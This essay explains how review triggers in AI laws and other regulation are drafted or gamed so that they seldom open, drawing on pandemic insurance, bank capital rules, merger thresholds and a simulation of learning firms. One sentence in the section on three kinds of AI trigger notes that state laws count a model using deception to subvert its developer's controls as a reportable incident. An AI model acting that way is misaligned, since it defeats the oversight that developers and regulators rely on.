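# Threshold gaming in AI regulation: how narrow triggers keep reviews from opening

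## What a review trigger is and how it can fail

A review trigger is a condition that, when met, requires someone to report, investigate, correct or stop an AI system. AI laws and AI companies' own safety policies rely heavily on such triggers. Most triggers include a number, such as a count of deaths, an amount of computing or a test score. The threshold is the level at which the duty begins. Threshold gaming means setting, interpreting, measuring or approaching that level so that the review does not open. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the ideas for analyzing it come from economics, law and the study of public services.

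Rules use triggers because no regulator could review every AI system in use. For each review, someone has to collect the records, test the system, question the staff and decide what went wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: officials compare a quantity with a set value and give more scrutiny to anyone above it. Some of its examples come from ordinary regulation. US federal labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping duties. The Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely, which focuses its examiners on the few banks whose failure could bring down others.

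A stated condition also lets a company work out in advance whether a duty will apply to it, and an outsider can sometimes check the answer. There is a decent case for starting with a narrow condition. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a new scheme for reporting AI incidents begin with a tightly defined set of harms, which officials would revise as reports came in, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made the useful reports hard to find. They also cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the responsible US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far larger. So a threshold that few cases reach may be working as its drafters intended, but it fails if the cases they meant to cover do not reach it either.

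### The seven components of a trigger

Seven components determine whether a trigger ever opens a review: the quantity measured, the unit the measurement covers, the threshold level, the time window, who measures, who bears the burden of proof, and what opens when the condition is met.

The European Union's AI Act has a trigger whose parts are easy to see. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The quantity is therefore training compute, the unit is one model and the level is 10^25 FLOP. There is no time window, since the operations add up over the whole of training. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*,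 the provider measures the compute itself and must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider also bears the burden of proof, so if it believes that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, it must substantiate that claim or the classification stands. Classification brings additional duties and a place on a public list.

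American states have made other choices. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, concerns catastrophic risks. It defines these by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Sixty people hurt in sixty separate accidents would therefore not count. Illinois sets a low standard of proof for incident reports. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so it cannot wait until it is certain. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

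The quantity a trigger uses largely determines who can measure it and when. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get test results only once the model exists and measure effects on the public only after release. Outsiders can rerun a risk test, but they can verify compute only with help from whoever runs the data centre, and they may be unable to find out the size of a training dataset. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against letting a company decide alone whether a rule covers it. An earlier AI rule in New York allowed this and produced widespread "null compliance", in which companies stay silent and outsiders can't tell whether they are breaking the rule or fall outside it.

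### An invented example

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI model for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. Its policy calls for a full review if the model's error rate exceeds 5% in a quarter. In one quarter, the model sorts 10,000 patients. It makes errors on 20% of the 1,000 who arrive at night (200 errors) and 3% of the other 9,000 (270 errors). The overall error rate is 4.7%, so under the policy as written, no review opens despite the high error rate at night. The night error rate could rise to 23% without opening a review, because the overall rate would still not exceed 5%.

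Each row of the table changes one component and leaves the others alone.

| Component | In the example | A change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of patients sorted wrongly | Gap between the night error rate and the rate for everyone else | The gap is 17 points, so a review opens |
| Unit | The whole hospital | Each shift | The night shift stands at 20%, so a review opens |
| Level | Above 5% | Above 4% | 4.7% is enough, so a review opens |
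| Time window | A quarter | A month | A review opens in any month when night patients make up 15% of the total |
| Who measures | The hospital | An outside auditor who rereads the records | A review opens if the auditor finds 31 errors that the hospital missed |
| Burden of proof | The recorded rate decides | The hospital must show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than 5% | The hospital cannot show it, so a review opens |
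| What opens | A full review | A one-day check of the figures by shift | Still nothing at 5%, but so cheap a check could have a much lower threshold |

A 4% threshold would hardly ever set off false alarms. If the model erred on 3% of patients both day and night, chance would typically move the quarterly figure by only about 0.17 percentage points. The monthly window works because the mix of patients shifts from month to month. When night patients make up 15% of a month's arrivals, the overall error rate is 5.55%, but quieter months pull the quarterly average back down.

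The burden of proof matters because a single quarter's patients are only a sample of how the model performs. At the usual level of confidence, a recorded rate of 4.7% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.05%, so a hospital that had to prove its true rate was below 5% would fail. If patients had to prove that the true rate was above 5%, the recorded rate would need to reach about 5.4%.

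If the hospital instead pooled its figures with those of three sister hospitals of the same size, where the model errs on 3% of patients, the combined error rate would be 3.4%, and the errors on night patients would be even harder to notice.

If a trigger's consequence is severe, everyone who would bear it has a reason to argue for a high threshold, while a mild consequence can start early. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English public health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) borrow a phrase to describe most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials". Such indicators give a reason to investigate but are poor measures of how things stand. The hospital's managers treated the 4.7% figure as a measure of how things stood rather than a reason to investigate.

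### Two failures

A trigger like the hospital's can fail because it is drafted too narrowly, so that few of the cases it was meant for meet its terms. It can also fail because organisations learn where the threshold lies and stay just short of it. Better wording or a lower threshold can fix narrow drafting, but organisations that stayed just short of the old threshold may do the same with the new one.

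Lawyers know this drafting problem from the distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Legislators fill in a rule before anyone acts, while courts or officials fill in a standard afterwards. Rules are easier to predict, but anyone who drafts in advance will miss some cases they would have wanted to catch (under-inclusiveness) and catch others they would have let go (over-inclusiveness). The hospital's 5% rule is under-inclusive for night patients. A standard that required a review whenever the model is unsafe for a substantial group of patients would cover them, but people would have to argue each time about what "substantial" means. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question, so the hospital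 could instead write a more detailed rule with a limit for each shift. European legislators combined the two approaches. There is a fixed threshold of 10^25, but the European Commission can also classify a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

An organization can adjust its conduct to stay just inside a threshold only once the rule exists. Suppose the invented hospital's night error rate rises to 25% in the next quarter, which would bring the overall rate to 5.2%. The managers then add 500 routine appointments, which the model is very unlikely to get wrong. The overall rate falls to 4.95%, but night patients are no safer. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which firms remain formally compliant while choosing cheaper forms of compliance or finding loopholes. A clearer rule should reduce honest mistakes, but it also makes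 the edge easier to find. The paper uses the term "boundary mass" for the share of firms whose conduct lies in a narrow band just inside the line.

Goodhart's law is the best-known statement of why a measure deteriorates once something depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart (1984), writing about British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management*, argued that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, start from a regulator who cannot observe the real goal and sets a threshold on a proxy, a quantity measured in its place. They distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional mechanism, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so a high score partly reflects lucky error. In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that held in the ordinary range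 breaks down at the far end, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits. Both can occur without gaming. The causal mechanism arises when the regulator's own intervention disturbs the link between proxy and goal, and the adversarial mechanism arises when other people with their own aims act on the proxy. However, LSE's *Impact case study* on Gwyn Bevan's research concludes that targets backed by sanctions can work where they accurately measure something important and resist manipulation, as with ambulance response times, but that gaming may undermine them where only proxies are available, as in policing.

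Neither failure requires bad faith. SB 53's threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue through ordinary legislative bargaining, and a California Assembly committee said openly that the change was one of several made "to address opposition concerns". As for conduct, Bevan and Hood sort service providers into four types. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" neither draw attention to their failures nor manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals behind a target but game it when they have reason and opportunity. Only "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. Reactive gamers are probably the most instructive type. When English family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies would not book appointments further ahead than that. Bevan and Hood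 also expect honest organisations to drift towards gaming as they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

A regulator who sees only that everyone has met the target therefore knows little about their performance. An organisation may perform well throughout, or only where someone measures it. It may have met the target without achieving its purpose, or it may have manipulated the data. Bevan and Hood argue that central controllers cannot tell these outcomes apart unless they know which types of provider they are dealing with. Regulators face the same problem when a review trigger has never opened a review.

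### Three kinds of AI trigger

AI rules use three kinds of triggers. Coverage triggers determine which models and developers a law applies to. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. These laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Only a few companies currently qualify.

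Incident triggers start from an event, which those three states call a "critical safety incident". The term includes a catastrophic risk coming true and a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls. Developers have 15 days to report one in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The EU's counterpart is the "serious incident".

Capability triggers depend on what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer usually sets the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, as the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains, but the developers choose those thresholds.

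In the state laws, the other two kinds of trigger apply only to covered developers. A developer whose models all stay under 10^26 operations does not have to report critical safety incidents to these states, however severe, or publish any capability thresholds.

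## How a threshold can be written so that it is seldom met

People argue mostly about the number in a trigger, but the wording around it can affect how often a review opens as much as the number does. Halving the casualty figure in SB 53, for example, would still leave out harm spread over many separate accidents. Six drafting choices can make a trigger seldom met whatever its number, though each also has a legitimate use.

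### Six drafting choices

Many triggers require harm that has already happened. Drafters like them because deaths and financial losses are easy to count and hard to dispute. But a dangerous fault may do no damage most of the times it occurs. If a fault injures someone one time in 20, a trigger based on injuries will miss its first occurrence 95% of the time, and on average the review will open at the twentieth. Near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) never count. The state AI laws' definition of a critical safety incident includes one trigger of this kind, which is met when a catastrophic risk comes true.

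Drafters can also make a trigger hard to meet by requiring several conditions at once. Suppose a trigger has four independent conditions, each of which holds in 70% of the serious cases the trigger is meant to catch. All four hold in only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24% of those cases, so the trigger misses about 76% of them, although each condition alone would miss only 30%.

| Number of joined conditions | Each holds in 70% of serious cases | Each holds in 80% | Each holds in 90% |
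|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 64% | 81% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 66% |
| 7 | 8% | 21% | 48% |

Real conditions are rarely independent. If the same cases satisfy all four, the trigger still catches 70% of all cases, but if the conditions tend to exclude one another, it may catch none. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) describes such a conflict, in which an outbreak may reach a required number of deaths too slowly to meet a separate condition on how fast cases are growing.

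Joining the conditions with "and" reduces false alarms. If each of the four conditions also holds in 20% of harmless cases, a threshold with only one condition would open a review in a fifth of harmless cases, while a threshold requiring all four would do so in about one in 600. Joining the same conditions with "or" would open reviews in 99% of serious cases and 59% of harmless ones.

A lagging indicator changes only after what it measures has changed. Court judgments, insurance claims and annual accounts are all lagging indicators. They are reliable evidence, partly because the events behind them are over. If an indicator registers a problem nine months after it starts, and the problem becomes irreversible after six, the review will open too late.

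Averaging over a long window hides short periods of frequent failure. An AI system that fails in 12% of cases for one month and in 2% for the other eleven has a yearly failure rate of 2.8%, assuming equal use each month, so it would not reach a 5% annual threshold. Drafters average figures because monthly ones vary by chance, especially when a system handles few cases.

A requirement to prove cause can exclude nearly every injury. Suppose 100 users of a service would suffer a certain injury in a year anyway, and a faulty AI system injures 50 more. For any one of the 150 injured people, the chance that the system was responsible is one in three. If the law counts an injury only when the system more likely than not caused it, and nothing else distinguishes the cases, the official count is zero, even though anyone could see the 50 additional injuries by comparing the total with the previous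 year's.

Finally, a law may leave the regulated company to interpret key words such as "material" and "serious". Plainer words can cause disputes too. Madhav and colleagues recall the litigation over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center in 2001 were one event or two, which affected large insurance payments. SB 53's phrase "single incident" could lead to a similar dispute. If one faulty model harms people through a thousand different customers, a developer could argue that there were a thousand incidents, each far too small to meet the threshold.

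### Pandemic insurance and the second country

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Donors paid insurance premiums, investors put up the capital, and the poorest countries would receive the money if an outbreak met conditions agreed in advance. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the conditions for COVID-19:

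- a rolling total of at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in the countries that the Bank serves
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- confirmed cases above 20% of all cases
- more than one country affected, with at least 20 deaths in each
- exponential growth in cases, as confirmed by an outside calculation agent

An outbreak had to meet every condition at once, and Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* counts seven. The confirmation rule shows how a reasonable demand for proof can work against the people an instrument is meant to help. Madhav and colleagues call it "a cruel irony" that laboratories able to confirm cases may be scarcest in the poor and fragile states that most need the money.

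The insurance had separate conditions for Ebola, and it paid nothing for an epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. A World Bank official told Karin Strohecker of Reuters that the bonds required "a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country". Madhav and colleagues found only four deaths outside the country, all in Uganda, where a family had crossed the border to seek treatment. For comparison, the COVID-19 conditions required 20 deaths in each of at least two countries.

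Madhav and colleagues think much of the criticism missed its target. They argue that the Bank built the facility for epidemics that cross borders, so critics should have attacked that purpose and not the trigger. They are right that the contract did what it described. But whether the purpose or the trigger was to blame, the condition had a perverse effect, because the more successfully health workers kept Ebola inside one country, the less likely the insurance was to help pay for their work.

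The facility also had a separate "cash window", money that a steering body could spend at its discretion. According to the World Bank, the window provided $11.4 million for an earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the larger epidemic in 2019. The insurance class that covered Ebola held $150 million.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted by Good Authority, argues that the Bank accepted such demanding terms because attracting investors to the bonds meant "designing them to reduce the probability of payout". In Meenan's less damning account, investors wanted an unambiguous description of when they would lose their money, and every extra condition lowered the premium that donors paid by making a payout less likely. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made the bonds harder to understand. A budget that has to buy a fixed amount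 of cover will push drafters towards narrow terms even if nobody wants the insurance to fail.

COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but late. The growth condition first held on 31 March 2020. The calculation also needed data from the following week, and the agent reported the result in mid-April. By then the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, which Meenan notes came from 59 countries. The insurance paid $195.84 million, more than the $107.2 million donors had spent on premiums. The last of the money reached the countries by the end of September.

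The newer Pandemic Fund (2025) has a much simpler main trigger for emergency money. Its board considers financing once the World Health Organization declares an international public health emergency. But such a declaration depends on expert and political judgement, and Madhav and colleagues cite research that found the criteria were applied inconsistently. A G20 playbook on pandemic finance lists complex trigger criteria and the need for emergency declarations among the causes of past delays.

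### Bank capital and bank size

In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, the US Congress required regulators to take "prompt corrective action" against weak banks. The trigger is capital, roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Under the ratios in force in 2011, a bank was undercapitalised if its total capital fell below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or if its core capital fell below 4% of either its risk-weighted assets or its average total assets. It then had to submit a plan to restore its capital. Regulators generally had to close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, dropped to 2% of its assets.

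Congress joined these conditions with "or", so failing one ratio was enough. But all of them measured capital, which was a weakness because capital falls late. A bank's managers may make poor loans for years before borrowers stop paying and the bank records the losses.

*Bank Regulation* (2011), a study of the financial crisis by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 295 bank failures between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these banks, 270 had met the trigger by becoming undercapitalised before they failed, and 25 had not. Yet all 270 cost the deposit insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that never met the trigger. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found no statistically significant benefit from the process the trigger starts. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised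 for two quarters or less.

Regulators had known about most of these banks for much longer. In a sample of 252 failures, 82.5% of the banks had appeared on a watch or review list in the two years before failing, and the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. GAO also built a statistical model that included bad loans, earnings and readily saleable assets. As of early 2008, the model's average estimated risk of failure within a year was about 20% for banks that later failed without ever meeting the capital trigger, and about 3% for healthy banks.

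GAO's *Bank Supervision* had already recommended in 1991 that Congress tie mandatory action to specific unsafe practices, because regulators were concentrating on capital and neglecting the causes of its decline. Congress added standards on management and asset quality, but regulators could choose whether to demand a plan from a bank that did not meet them, and GAO found that they seldom did so. In 1995, David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King, whose study GAO cites, applied the new capital thresholds to banks of the 1980s and found that most of those at significant risk of failure would not have counted as undercapitalised. Regulators answered that nobody had designed the system for a downturn as sharp as that of 2008. This is true, but losses to the insurance fund are largest in sharp downturns.

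Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. A 2018 law had raised the threshold for automatically applying stricter federal standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, though it let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. The Federal Reserve also raised its own threshold for heightened supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years, according to the *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review.

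The rules added to the delay by measuring a bank's size as an average over four quarters. A bank that adds $15 billion each quarter holds more than $122 billion before its average reaches $100 billion. Banks then had long transition periods after crossing the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank crossed it in June 2021, but its first stress test by supervisors was not due until 2024. The Federal Reserve calculated that the test would have come in 2020 under the earlier rules.

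The 2019 rules that carried out the law also ended an either-or test for full liquidity requirements, which had covered any bank with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020. Under the old requirements, it would have been about $8 billion short of liquid assets in December 2022, unless it had changed its business to comply with them or avoid them. Its capital looked healthy, with a main ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022, or 10.4% after subtracting unrealised losses on securities that it held for sale.

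Even after closer supervision began, the way supervisors interpreted problems and the amount of proof they sought delayed action. The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. The shortfall broke a regulation and should have led supervisors to demand an immediate fix, but both they and the bank's managers called it "operational". Supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required it. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they could deliver it.

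It is uncertain how much the higher threshold contributed to the bank's collapse. The Federal Reserve warns that it is hard to apportion causes after a single failure. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argues that the review should have looked at inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions instead of blaming the 2018 reform. The bank also had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so earlier scrutiny would have helped only if supervisors had made it fix what they found.

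### The case for high thresholds

False alarms are expensive, and they become very common when the danger is rare. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI systems, ten of them dangerous, and each review costs $200,000. A low threshold that flags nine of the dangerous systems and 20% of the harmless ones leads to 207 reviews, at a cost of $41.4 million. A high threshold that flags four of the dangerous systems and 1% of the harmless ones leads to 14 reviews, at a cost of $2.8 million.

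Suppose the regulator has staff for 50 reviews a year. With the low threshold, it has 207 cases and cannot tell which are serious. If it picks 50 at random, it will find about two dangerous systems, half as many as with the high threshold. A regulator that could rank the cases would do better, so the argument for the high threshold is strongest when the reports all look alike. Regulators do face staff shortages. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37% while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3%.

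An exact threshold lets companies plan, and it lets officials act quickly because the decision has already been made. Madhav and colleagues value it as protection from the political pressure that builds once a crisis has begun and powerful people do not want it declared. Complicated rules lose this advantage. Silicon Valley Bank regularly hired consultants to prepare for its move into a stricter category, and its supervisors spent considerable effort working out which rules applied.

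Reviews burden small firms more because much of the cost is the same regardless of a company's size. A $200,000 review costs 4% of yearly revenue for a firm that earns $5 million, and 0.04% for one that earns $500 million. A low threshold could therefore protect large companies from smaller competitors.

Low thresholds can discourage people from looking for problems. Madhav and colleagues note that South Africa suffered for being the first country to detect and report the omicron variant of the coronavirus. A company that faces a costly investigation after every anomaly has a reason to monitor its systems less closely. If only grave events have heavy consequences, it can safely keep better records of the rest.

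All of these arguments concern costs, and a simple rule sets them against the harm. A review is worth opening when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of the review:

*p × L > C*

The American judge Learned Hand used much the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether someone had been negligent. Suppose a warning sign precedes a serious accident 1% of the time and the accident would cost $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000, so a $200,000 review is worth opening. If the probability is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $50,000 and the review is not worth its cost. The review breaks even at a probability of 0.4%, which is its cost divided by the loss from an accident.

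| Loss if the harm occurs | Break-even probability for a $200,000 review | Break-even probability for a $10,000 check |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| $50 million | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.001% |

The rule assumes that a review would prevent the harm. If it would do so only half the time, each break-even probability doubles. The cost should also include the indirect effects of false alarms, such as the expensive precautions that GAO expects healthy banks to take to avoid a trigger. Somebody also has to estimate the probability, and for a new kind of AI system that estimate may be little better than a guess.

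### When a high threshold defeats its purpose

By this rule, a high threshold makes sense when the possible loss is modest or the review is expensive, but it is much harder to defend for catastrophes. With a loss of $1 billion, the property damage figure in SB 53, a $200,000 review pays for itself at a probability of one in 5,000. If the trigger is met only once the damage has happened, the threshold is certainty, and the review can only help to prevent the next catastrophe.

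The regulator's staff shortage does not by itself justify a high threshold either. In the example of the 1,000 systems, moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 193 reviews, which cost $38.6 million and find five more dangerous systems, or about $7.7 million for each. If a dangerous system would otherwise cause a $50 million accident, hiring the reviewers costs much less than the accidents would. The high threshold is the better choice only while the regulator cannot hire them, and a legislature that relies on this argument is making a decision about the regulator's budget.

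The fact that a threshold is seldom met is weak evidence that it was written too narrowly. *Consider inequality*, an article from the early months of COVID-19, reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions of the World Bank's insurance. That might be the right number for insurance against rare catastrophes. Checking requires a back-test, which means deciding which past outbreaks the insurance should have covered and then applying the conditions to each. Madhav and colleagues recommend doing this before anyone signs, and including an agreed list of events that should not set off the trigger. A threshold may also be seldom met because it works as a deterrent. Officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rules require to avoid mandatory action.

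It also matters how much can still be fixed when the trigger is met. The capital rules caught 92% of failing banks but did not measurably reduce the losses. The regulators GAO interviewed still valued the rules for closing banks, because the 90-day deadline gave state officials a firm basis for shutting a bank when they were under pressure to wait, and gave potential buyers time to examine its books. Closing a bank is drastic and hard to undo, so strong evidence and a late threshold are appropriate. But asking a bank to explain a rise in its bad loans takes little effort, and regulators could have done it while most of these banks still had more than a year to recover.

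## How organisations stay just inside a known threshold

Organisations benefit from stopping just short of a threshold because crossing it brings the full burden of a review at once. In *Bunching*, a guide to the research methods in this area, Kleven (2016) calls such a jump a "notch". At a "kink", by contrast, only the rate of increase changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further dollar of income.

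Suppose every project larger than 100 units needs a $200,000 review. A company whose most profitable size is above 100 can avoid the review by shrinking its project, but the profit it loses grows with the square of the cut: $2,000 for one unit, $50,000 for five and $200,000 for ten. Companies whose most profitable size is between 100 and 110 will therefore stop at 100, while those whose most profitable size is above 110 will accept the review. Projects will cluster at 100, with none between 100 and 110. If the review cost $800,000, this gap would extend to 120. If it cost $10,000, only companies within about two units of the threshold would shrink their projects.

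### Counting cases on each side

Researchers look for a cluster of cases just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Without gaming, the number of cases should change smoothly with size, so a sudden drop exactly at the threshold needs an explanation.

Under US law, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before completing a merger above a certain value, then wait up to 30 days. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, sorted 19,886 deals from 2001 to early 2020 by their distance from that year's threshold, in bins $2.5 million wide. For each bin, they used the average of the two neighbouring bins as the expected number of deals. The bin just below the threshold had 176 deals, compared with an expected 121, and the bin just above it had 96, compared with an expected 141.

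This method somewhat exaggerates the excess, because the expected number on each side of the threshold depends on the distorted bin on the other side. The study's figures imply that the next bins out held about 146 deals below the threshold and 106 above it. A straight line between those two gives about 133 deals just below the threshold and 119 just above, so the excess is closer to 43 deals than 55, which is still about a third more than expected.

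Some deals could also fall just below the threshold because people like round prices, not because the companies are avoiding review. In the *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018), the economist Thomas Wollmann counts 293 deals at exactly $50 million, against only five to ten in each of the narrow price ranges nearby. The notification threshold was exactly $50 million until 2005, and Kepler and colleagues count a deal at exactly the threshold as just below it. But they found no jump among hotel and real estate deals, which never need notification and whose buyers presumably like round prices too. They also found no jump when they used the following year's threshold. When they repeated the test at 100 false thresholds, the real one produced the strongest result.

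An excess of 55 deals over 19 years is about three a year. Kepler and colleagues equate this to a rise of nearly 6% in the number of in-depth merger investigations, but that assumes all 55 deals would have led to one.

Xufeng He gives a formula for boundary mass. For *N* firms, where firm *i* has a level of risk *rᵢ*, the threshold is *θ* and the band just inside it has width *ε*, it is:

*B = (1/N) × Σ 1{0 ≤ θ − rᵢ ≤ ε}*

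The expression in braces equals 1 for each firm whose risk lies inside the band and 0 for all others. With a threshold of 0.58 and a band width of 0.045, the band runs from 0.535 to 0.58.

Boundary mass means little unless it is compared with an expected value. In the merger data, 366 of the 19,886 deals lay within 10% below the threshold, a boundary mass of 1.8%. Most deals were far too small to come near the threshold, so this low share does not show that gaming was rare. A high boundary mass can likewise be harmless if most firms would have been just below the threshold even without a review to avoid.

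### A simulation of firms that learn

He's simulation models what happens when a regulator makes a rule machine-readable, so that software can check whether a firm complies. Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, from exceeding the rule's requirements by a wide margin to breaking it openly. Firms learn by trial and error which strategies pay, and they copy profitable competitors. Consumers respond to price, quality, reputation and perceived risk. He ran the simulation 30 times for each of five regimes and averaged the results over the last 30% of the periods, after the firms had done most of their learning.

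The simulation separates a firm's actual risk from the score the regulator sees. A more precise score can make firms look more tightly clustered even if no firm's actual risk has changed.

| Regime | Conduct boundary mass | Signal boundary mass | Consumer harm | Share of firms over the threshold | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0.223 | 0 |
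| Machine-readable rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0.271 | 0 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated after harm or clustering | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Machine-readable rule, regulator learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.185 | 3.111 |
| Machine-readable rule, updated, with random audit margins and an outcome backstop | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

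In He's model, making the fixed rule machine-readable raised the average number of firms just inside the threshold from about 29 of the 80 to about 33, and harm rose by 15%. The regulator's scores changed much more than the firms' conduct did, so a regulator watching only the scores would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour. In a separate check, He made the score more precise and changed nothing else. The share of firms whose conduct was just inside the threshold was then only 0.376, or about 30 of the 80. This suggests that most of the increase came from other things that machine-readable rules change in the model, such as how fast firms adjust and how readily they copy each other.

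Updating the rule reduced harm a little but had no reliable effect on boundary mass, because many firms moved to the new threshold. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better on both measures, but it changed the rule so often that real firms would have struggled to plan.

The fifth regime kept the expected number of audits the same but used random margins to make it harder to predict where they would fall. It also added an outcome backstop, which opens a review when a noisy and partly delayed measure of harm gets too high, whether or not a firm is inside the threshold. In a further test, He removed these elements one at a time, with 12 runs for each version. Harm rose only from 0.177 to 0.179 without the random margins, but to 0.197 without the backstop. A version with neither element but a third more audits had similar harm, at 0.196.

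The vague rule did about as well as this elaborate design. Its harm was 0.175 and its boundary mass was the lowest of all, although slightly more firms broke it. This is weak evidence for vague rules, because the model leaves out courts and conflicting legal advice, where vagueness tends to be expensive. But it means the backstop mostly repaired damage that the machine-readable rule had caused.

All of the data are synthetic, and He chose the parameters. In the model, moving from wide compliance towards the threshold cuts a firm's costs and raises harm by assumption. Making a rule machine-readable also directly increases copying and the harm that loopholes do, so the rise in harm is partly built in. The very small p-values He reports describe variation between runs of the simulation and are not evidence about real firms. The results also depend on the choice of band. With a band of 0.080,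 the gap between the vague and machine-readable rules shrinks from 0.045 to 0.012, and the fifth regime no longer reduces boundary mass, because so wide a band includes firms that comply comfortably. The simulation is useful for showing how gaming could arise and for suggesting which remedies to test first.

### When the US raised its merger threshold

Evidence on what firms do below a threshold comes from a change in the same merger law. In 2001, the US raised the notification threshold for mergers from about $10–15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers of the newly exempt size with larger ones that still required notification, before and after the change. Within each group, the study also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers, because ups and downs in the economy should affect both kinds, but only competitors have much to fear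 from an antitrust review.

The sample covers more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. According to the online appendix, notifications of newly exempt mergers fell from an average of 1,732 a year to five. Investigations of these mergers fell from about 160 a year to 12, or from roughly one merger in 13 to one in 130. These investigation counts are partly estimates, because Wollmann had figures for only one of the two agencies on some investigations and doubled them. Investigations of the larger mergers fell only from 286 a year to 250. The change led to about 324 additional mergers between competitors each year. The results barely changed when Wollmann left out the software industry or all deals above $150 million.

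Most of these companies did not need to game the threshold, because they could buy a competitor for $30 million, far below it, and no longer expect a review. The study therefore measures how much review deters the deals it covers, not how many firms squeeze under the threshold. Wollmann could not test for squeezing because so many deals were valued at exactly $50 million. He doubted that it was common, since the law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. In a later study of kidney dialysis companies, he found no cluster of deals just below the threshold and attributed this to the legal risk. Kepler and colleagues did find a cluster, but they studied the whole economy, so both findings may be right.

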